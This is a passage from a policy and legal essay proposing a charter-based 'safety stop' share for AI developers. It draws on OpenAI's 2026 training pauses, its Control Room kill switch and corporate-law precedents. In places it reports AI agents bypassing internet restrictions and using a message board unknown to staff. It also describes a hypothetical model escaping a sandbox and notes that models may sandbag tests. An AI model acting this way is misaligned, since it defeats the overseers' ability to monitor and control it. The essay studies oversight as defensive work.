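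OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Under rules OpenAI had announced a month earlier, teams were expected to pause a run if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

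OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had run more security tests. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*. The wider pause was slightly shorter than 11 days because OpenAI first stopped only the affected run. It abandoned training of the affected model.

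During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

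### Who gave the orders

OpenAI has not named the person or body that ordered either pause, writing in its public accounts only that "we" paused the work. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the safety committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, is no more definite about the committee's role, stating that the company's judgements "may be reviewed" with the internal group and overseen by the committee.

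Altman or other senior managers most likely made both decisions. The committee may have pressed them in private, as the Reuters trustees say they do with Thomson Reuters, but there is no public evidence that it did.

The pauses show that a leading developer can stop its most important training for days or weeks and then restart it, and that managers will sometimes accept the expense and delay without an outsider forcing them to. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research in August, and estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the monitored work. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

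But managers had their own reasons to stop. They had just suffered an embarrassing break-in, and Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought more researchers would have left without a pause. He told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to check a model's alignment internally (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Days earlier, Anthropic had announced that it did not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. A real veto matters most when managers see no need to pause and the committee disagrees. OpenAI has disclosed nothing that shows how such a dispute would end.

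### Carrying out a stop order

On 9 November OpenAI announced a system for stopping research jobs, which it calls Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. A researcher who starts a job gets an identification number for it from Control Room. A job that lets a model act as an agent must also have an approved safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough.
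2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends its number to the software that runs the model, which checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
3. To stop the job, Control Room marks the number as terminated. The software then refuses all further requests from that job.

The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking every request. If Control Room itself fails, the software refuses every request. The rest of the job's code may keep running but gets nothing more from the model, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. A researcher or a monitoring system can order the stop.

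Control Room would have helped in September, when the automatic stop failed. It would not have settled the confusion about whether to stop, because the 35 seconds begin only after a person or monitoring system has decided to stop. It also covers only research, and OpenAI has separate systems for withdrawing models that customers use.

OpenAI has not disclosed whether the safety committee can send an order through Control Room. The committee could presumably tell managers to send one, which would be quick if they agreed and could take much longer if they objected. OpenAI has also signed agreements that give four outside evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, access to its models, staff and monitoring records. The evaluators could become a valuable source of information for the committee, but ITPro's report on the agreements mentions no power to stop anything.

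### How each halt works

The table separates the committee's power from the pauses that OpenAI imposed on itself, since there is no evidence that the committee ordered them.

| | Founders Share | US Steel golden share | OpenAI safety committee | OpenAI's 2026 pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | An unapproved holder reaches 15% or seeks 30%, or the company proposes a listed step | US Steel plans a listed step, such as idling a plant | The committee finds a release unsafe | The July break-in, and unauthorised internet access in September |
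| **Information** | Public filings and reports from the company | Company and press reports, and one government-appointed director | Safety information from the company, and the chair's access to its board meetings | Automated monitoring and staff |
| **Decision-maker** | The trustees | The president or a designee | Four members of the Foundation's board in 2025 | Undisclosed, but probably senior managers |
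| **Speed** | No deadline, and silence counts as refusal | Under a month at Granite City | Unknown, as there is no public record of its use | About two and a half hours for the September run, and up to 35 seconds after an order since November |
| **How it ends** | The trustees consent or withdraw their notice | The president consents, or the company drops its plan | The committee is satisfied with the safety measures | OpenAI decides that its safeguards are adequate |

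## Drafting a safety stop on the Founders Share model

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but the company's framework gives Sam Altman or someone he designates the first decision on whether a model is safe enough, according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and its prospectus does not make clear who would decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) found no leading developer that had described who outside the company could stop anything. The paper overlooked OpenAI's committee, which belongs to the Foundation, but its finding was correct for stopping training.

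A share like the one at Reuters could fill this gap. Anthropic already has something similar. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T stock, which has no economic rights and elects a majority of the directors. A safety share would go further by letting its holder act on one model without first changing the board.

### The parts that transfer

The Founders Share's hundredfold vote and quorum rule are of little use for a safety stop, because companies start training runs without a shareholder vote or meeting. The useful parts are the protections around the share and the procedure for the Control Notice.

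| Part | In the articles of Thomson Reuters | Change for a safety share |
|---|---|---|
| No financial interest | The holder receives no dividend, and nothing if the company is wound up | None |
| Limits on transfer | The holder needs the board's approval | Allow a transfer only to a successor that the articles name |
| Consent before the share's rights change | The company needs it even for indirect changes, and to forgive a breach | Add any move of models, research staff or computing contracts out of the group |
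| Opinion that nobody can challenge | The trustees' opinion in a Control Notice is final | Protect it only if the trustees act in good faith |
| Right to demand information | A shareholder who does not answer within 14 days becomes an Acquiring Person | Direct the demand at the company, and cut the deadline to 24 hours |
| Withdrawal | The trustees must withdraw the notice once they believe the threat is over, and can issue another | State in advance what would end the stop, and add an expiry date |

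The articles of Thomson Reuters allow the Founders Share to be transferred if the board approves. The outright ban on transfers came from the trustees' own constitution. An AI developer should put the ban in its own charter, because otherwise its board could approve a transfer from a holder that has tired of the role to one friendlier to the board.

The charter must also require the holder's consent without exception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If a safety share had a similar exception, the people it was meant to stop could vote it away. Having no exceptions would make a bad holder hard to remove, so the charter would need a way to replace individual trustees for misconduct.

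The most valuable detail in the table may be that a Reuters shareholder who withholds information is presumed to be a threat. A developer that withheld a test result could face the same presumption. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that the company's Class T stock entitles the trust to notice of certain company actions, but notice of an action is not evidence of whether it is safe.

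### The parts that must be new

The Founders Share is triggered by a count of shares, and a safety share needs triggers that are almost as easy to check. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short, published list of triggers: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting AI agents work outside a sandbox (a sealed test environment). An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues for a narrower power that applies only when a developer wants to make a model broadly available, so that regulators do not interfere with training. That would burden developers less, but it would not have covered OpenAI's most serious incidents of 2026, which happened during training or testing.

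The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A developer can make a model more capable with extra training that stays under a threshold, and better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Crossing the threshold should therefore only require the company to run tests and report the results, while a failed test should allow the stop to be used.

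Drafters could start from the developers' own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting both release and development as common elements. But *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a government-led AI programme, says the policies do not define their danger levels well and generally do not specify the tests that would detect them. A safety stop would therefore need a named test and a numerical threshold for each trigger.

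The trustees would also need technical staff. Reuters' trustees can read the agency's news for themselves, but nobody can judge a model by looking at it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent team inside each developer, with the same access as an employee and paid from a pooled fund so that no developer pays its own examiners. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) draw on their experience on the body that reviews Meta's content decisions to argue that overseers must control their own membership and have money that the company cannot take back. The Reuters trustees have nearly full control of their membership, but Thomson Reuters can reclaim most of the money they do not spend.

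Good access does not guarantee that anyone will understand the evidence in time. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. A model may also recognise a test and do badly on it to hide what it can do. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* therefore puts the burden of proof on the developers, who would have to convince a board that a model was safe before training, before the later stages of training, before internal use and before giving the model new permissions. This is stricter than a stop notice, and the paper says that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A company might accept a share that could stop it after a failed test, but it would be much less likely to accept one that stopped it until it had proved such a model safe, which it could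 not yet do.

Speed matters more for a safety stop than it does at Reuters, where the trustees have no deadline and silence counts as refusal. If the same rule applied to training runs, trustees could halt a company by never meeting. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed that developers submit models to an outside standards body up to 30 days before release, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. That much time may suit a planned release, but if a model were escaping from its test environment, the trustees would have to decide within the hour.

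Finally, someone has to carry out the order, because a company's articles bind the company but its engineers take instructions from managers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* would appoint one person as the only intermediary needed to execute a pause. Senior staff would rotate through the job and have no contact with the model during their turn, in case it persuaded them not to act. Any employee could ask for an immediate halt, but a pause of more than an hour would need a senior person's approval, which limits the damage a saboteur could do. A developer could copy the arrangement by writing the duty to carry out a pause into that person's employment contract.

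### A model stop notice

The clause below adapts the Control Notice. The "holder" is the company that owns the safety share, and its directors are the trustees. The "reviewer" is the second approver, an outside body with technical staff. The "stop officer" is the employee who carries out the order.

1. At least seven days before the company starts a training run above the stated size, lets its staff use a new model or releases one, it must send the holder the results of every listed test.
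2. The trustees may issue a stop notice if they believe in good faith that a model has failed a listed test. They may also issue one if the company has not answered a request for test evidence within 24 hours.
3. Two trustees must sign the notice. It must name the model, the reason, the activity that the company must halt and what would end the halt.
4. The company must halt that activity within one hour of receiving the notice. The stop officer must act without asking anyone's permission, and the company may not punish anyone for obeying.
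5. The notice lapses after 72 hours unless a majority of all the trustees confirms that the reason still applies. It lapses after 14 days unless the reviewer extends it, for up to 30 days at a time. Neither period runs while the company is late with evidence.
6. The company may ask for a retest, on terms that the reviewer sets before it begins. The trustees must withdraw the notice within 24 hours of learning that the model has passed.
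7. Nobody may challenge the notice on the ground that the trustees were wrong about the facts. A court may decide whether they acted in good faith and whether the test was on the list.

One trustee can sign a Control Notice, but two must sign a stop notice because it takes effect at once and can halt a profitable activity. Unlike a Control Notice, a stop notice also expires unless the trustees act to keep it in place, so a stop cannot continue merely because they have failed to meet.

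The holder's silence also has the opposite effect from silence at Reuters. If seven days pass without a notice, the company can go ahead.

### A failed test and a rival's release

Suppose a developer called Larkfield plans to release a model on Monday the 9th. A week earlier, it sends the trustees its test results. One listed test gives the model 200 chances to escape a sandbox and allows one escape. The model escaped seven times. A rival is due to release a similar model on Thursday the 5th.

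Two trustees sign a notice at noon on Monday the 2nd. It halts the release, along with any internal use that gives the model internet access. It does not halt training of Larkfield's next model, which was not involved in the test. The stop officer cuts off the model's access before one o'clock.

On Tuesday, management disputes the result, saying that a badly configured firewall gave the model a way out that it would not have in normal use. The reviewer's engineers check the logs and find that the firewall explains four of the escapes, but the other three are still enough to exceed the limit. Larkfield's lawyers could go to court, but clause 7 rules out their main argument, that the trustees misread the evidence. The test was on the list, so arguing that it was not would fail.

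On Thursday morning the rival releases its model. The trustees have until noon to confirm the notice, and Larkfield's chief executive tells them that customers are leaving for a company that tests less carefully. This may be true, and their leaving might make the world less safe. But under the clause, the trustees decide only whether the model failed, so they confirm the notice. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Anthropic's safety policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. With an exception like that, Larkfield could have released its model on schedule.

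Larkfield then removes the tool that the model used to get out and asks for a retest. A model that sometimes escapes will sometimes pass by luck, so the terms of the retest matter. If Larkfield could keep repeating the 200-attempt test, even a bad model would have a good chance of eventually passing. The table compares repeating that test with running a single 600-attempt test that allows three escapes, the same rate per attempt.

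| How often the model really escapes | Passes one 200-attempt test | Passes at least one of three such tests | Passes one 600-attempt test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of attempts | 98% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% of attempts | 40% | 79% | 15% |
| 2% of attempts | 9% | 24% | 0.2% |

The longer test is much harder to pass for a model that escapes too often but no harder for one that rarely does, so the reviewer allows one retest of 600 attempts. The model escapes twice and passes on Wednesday the 11th, and the trustees withdraw the notice the next day. Larkfield releases the model three days late and a week after its rival. If the model had failed the retest, the notice would have lapsed on Monday the 16th unless the reviewer had extended it.

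### Can a share bind directors on operating decisions?

Delaware law matters most for AI developers because it governs both OpenAI's company and Anthropic. Under that law, the board manages the company unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. A long dispute over the investment bank Moelis & Company tested how far a company could depart from this rule by contract.

In 2014, Moelis signed an agreement with its founder and controlling shareholder that required his approval for a wide range of decisions. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The “Section 122 Revolution” and What to Do About It* describes the agreement as giving him a veto over all board decisions. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023. In February 2024, Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled that the main vetoes were void because they took away authority that the law reserved for the board.

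Lawyers had written many similar agreements for other companies, and the state legislature quickly changed the law to allow them. On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). It held that the fund had sued too late and did not decide whether the vetoes had been valid under the old law. The delay mattered only because the agreement was voidable, meaning that it stood unless somebody challenged it in time. It was voidable because the company could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) notes that even the Court of Chancery had accepted that the vetoes would have been valid in the charter.

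That is good support for a safety stop written into a Delaware charter, but it is not conclusive. The Moelis veto belonged to a founder with a large stake, and a court might scrutinize a stop more closely if it let an outsider with no money in the company halt its main business.

The 2024 amendment to Delaware's *General Corporation Law* provides a second route. A company can now agree with a current or prospective shareholder to "restrict or prohibit itself from taking actions specified in the contract", or to obtain the consent of named people or bodies first. The contract could specify a training run as one of those actions and name the reviewer as one of those bodies. The contract cannot contradict the charter or include anything that would be unlawful in a charter. The holder of the safety share would qualify as a shareholder even though the share paid nothing.

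A developer would do best to put the stop in both the charter and a contract. The charter binds whoever later owns the company, and shareholders cannot amend the stop without the holder's consent. The contract can contain details that would be awkward in a charter, such as the list of tests and the rules for the stop officer. A contract alone would be weaker, because the board and the holder could quietly agree to end it.

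English law also allows a company's articles to take a decision away from its directors. In *Quin & Axtens v Salmon* (1909), the articles of a London drapery business let either of two managing directors block the purchase or letting of premises. Salmon used his veto, and the other shareholders voted to go ahead anyway. The courts stopped them because an ordinary majority could not override the articles. A veto over training runs would rest on the same principle, though Salmon, like the founder of Moelis, was an insider with a large shareholding. Under the Companies Act 2006, directors must follow the company's constitution, which would include the stop.

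Ontario's official form for a company's articles has a box for restrictions on the company's business or powers. Thomson Reuters wrote "None" there and put its trustees' consent rights in the terms of the Founders Share. An AI developer incorporated in Ontario could use the box to state that it may not continue a training run after receiving a stop notice. Ontario also lets shareholders transfer directors' powers by agreement, but every shareholder must be a party to the agreement or bound by it, which is impractical for a listed company.

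### If the company ignores the notice

If Larkfield's chief executive had told the stop officer to leave the model running, the holder could have asked a court for an order to stop it. Damages would be useless, since the holder has no financial stake and the harm might fall on people outside the company. The contract should therefore state that money cannot repair a breach and that the company will not oppose an immediate order. These terms would not bind a judge, but they would make the holder's case easier.

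Even a quick court order could take days. By then the company might have finished a training run or published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Published weights cannot be recalled. The law also protects outsiders who deal with the company. In Delaware, an act is not invalid merely because the company had no power to do it. A shareholder or the state's attorney general can ask a court to prevent the act, and the court can cancel a contract if all the parties to it are before the court. It can award compensation for the resulting losses, but not for expected profits. A restriction in the charter would probably count as a lack of power. If so, a customer could lose access to a model and receive some compensation, but customers who already had copies might well keep them.

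The directors would face some personal risk. In Ontario and England, the law requires them to comply with the company's articles. In Delaware, a director who knowingly broke the charter would struggle to claim the legal protection for directors who act in good faith.

A stronger penalty could be modeled on the Control Notice, which at Reuters can give the trustees enough votes to replace the whole board, depending on who owns the company. A safety share could grant the same votes whenever the company failed to obey a stop notice within the hour, regardless of who owned the company. The holder would not run the company in normal times, so investors would have less reason to object. But calling a meeting and electing new directors would take longer than going to court, so the votes would mainly serve to deter directors from disobeying.

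Only a technical control would work within minutes. OpenAI's Control Room already refuses requests from any research job that lacks a current permission. A developer could set up a similar system in which a large job also needed the holder's permission and would stop if the holder withdrew it. The developer would have to trust the holder's security, because anyone who broke into the holder's systems could stop the developer's research.

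Trustees should also enforce every breach promptly. If they let the company ignore several notices, it could argue that they had waited too long, as the shareholder in Moelis had. The charter can state that failing to act on one breach does not excuse the next. The Reuters articles partly do this by requiring the trustees' consent to forgive a breach.

### Principles that support either answer

The Reuters trustees could use the fifth Trust Principle to justify a sale that the first principle seemed to forbid, and they never settled whether opinion columns were compatible with freedom from bias. A safety share based on a phrase such as "the benefit of humanity" would be similarly open to interpretation. Larkfield's managers could have argued that humanity would benefit if a careful developer stayed ahead.

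*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes a veto over military uses of AI, which would let an institution halt the use or distribution of research when credible risks of weaponisation emerge. A weakness of the proposal is that reasonable people would disagree about which risks are credible. The paper also recognises the danger of political capture.

Narrow triggers avoid most of these arguments but can miss a danger that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI's agents spent months using a message board that its staff did not know about, and a list of tests written in early 2026 might not have included a test for this. The best solution is a limited exception that would let the trustees, once for each model, halt it for up to 72 hours because of a serious concern, without a failed test. They could renew the halt only if the model then failed a test or the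 reviewer agreed. The halt would give investigators time to look for evidence, and a mistaken one would delay the company by at most three days.

Somebody must also keep the trigger list up to date. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that the list could be written so that it never binds. The company should therefore need the holder's consent to remove a test or raise a limit. The holder should need the reviewer's consent to add a test or lower a limit, because otherwise it could stop any model by inventing a test that the model would fail.

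### The controlling owner

The Founders Share lost most of its voting power when the trustees irrevocably approved Woodbridge as an owner. The problem would be similar at Anthropic, where the founders hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters.

A stop notice does not depend on votes, so it would bind a company with one owner as fully as one with thousands. To preserve this, the draft should have no equivalent of an Approved Person. If the trustees had to allow an exception, for example to let a new owner move models between data centres, it should cover one activity and expire within months.

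The controlling owner could still try to get around the share by moving the researchers and the model to another company it owned, so the consent list needs to cover such transfers. It could also influence the choice of trustees. Anthropic's founders helped select the first members of its trust. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the reliance on five individuals "a gamble of sorts". A nomination committee with outsiders, like the one at Reuters, would reduce that risk if its chair did not appoint most of its members.

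### The cost of refusing a company in trouble

The Reuters trustees accepted Thomson partly because they feared for Reuters' future without it. Trustees who believe that a refusal will destroy the company will look for a reason to consent. An AI developer's managers could also argue that a refusal would destroy the company, and they could cite larger sums. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

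The argument would be weak for a company with plenty of cash. Anthropic had about $131 billion in hand by the same account, and a two-week stop on one model would not bankrupt it. The argument would be much stronger at a smaller developer that needed a successful release to raise its next funding round. Its trustees might fear that a stop would end with a less careful company buying its models and staff.

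Automatic expiry limits the damage each stop does to the company. The trustees would only have to decide whether to delay one activity for three days, and then perhaps for two weeks, rather than whether to sacrifice the company. Existing products would stay on sale. The company could also write its contracts with customers and computing suppliers so that a stop notice postponed its obligations, and lenders would know about the risk before lending.

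But expiry favours a company willing to wait, because a developer could dispute the result for 14 days and then resume if the reviewer did nothing. Another Delaware case suggests the opposite default, where the restriction holds unless independent directors decide otherwise. At BRP Group, holders of interests dating from before its stock market listing had to approve certain company actions in advance. The Delaware Supreme Court's *BRP Group, Inc. v. Ruby Wagner* describes how BRP later agreed with the majority holder of those interests that it could act without this consent if the independent directors decided, unanimously and in good faith, that the action was in the best interest of BRP and its shareholders.

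In a safety share, this would keep a stop in force until the reviewer lifted it. The better default depends on whether the company can undo the activity. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes requiring larger majorities for potentially irreversible decisions. On that basis, a stop on publishing a model's weights should last until the reviewer lifts it, while a stop on training could lapse as in the model clause.

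The reviewer also shares the blame, which makes it easier for trustees to refuse when they are told they will ruin the company. The reviewer should not be one of the company's own committees. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed with President Trump to set up independent safety committees within or alongside their boards (Report, *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight*, 2026). Those committees will oversee auditors and safety teams, but the report mentions no power to stop a model.

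A government reviewer would have more authority, but perhaps too many other aims. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* argues that state ownership of important technology companies reliably leads to stagnation and cronyism. A reviewer would own nothing, so the stagnation argument applies less, but a president who could extend or end a stop could use that power to reward friends. The standards body that Hassabis proposed looks more suitable. Developers would fund it, the US government would back it, and independent technical experts would make up a majority of its board.

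A shared reviewer would also help with the hardest part of Larkfield's case, the rival's release. One company's trustees cannot stop another company from releasing a model. If both companies had issued safety shares and used the same reviewer, the rival's model would have faced the same escape test, and Larkfield's managers would have had less reason to complain. Stopping developers that had not issued such a share would take a law, such as the one that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in June 2026, which would let a federal agency block unsafe models.
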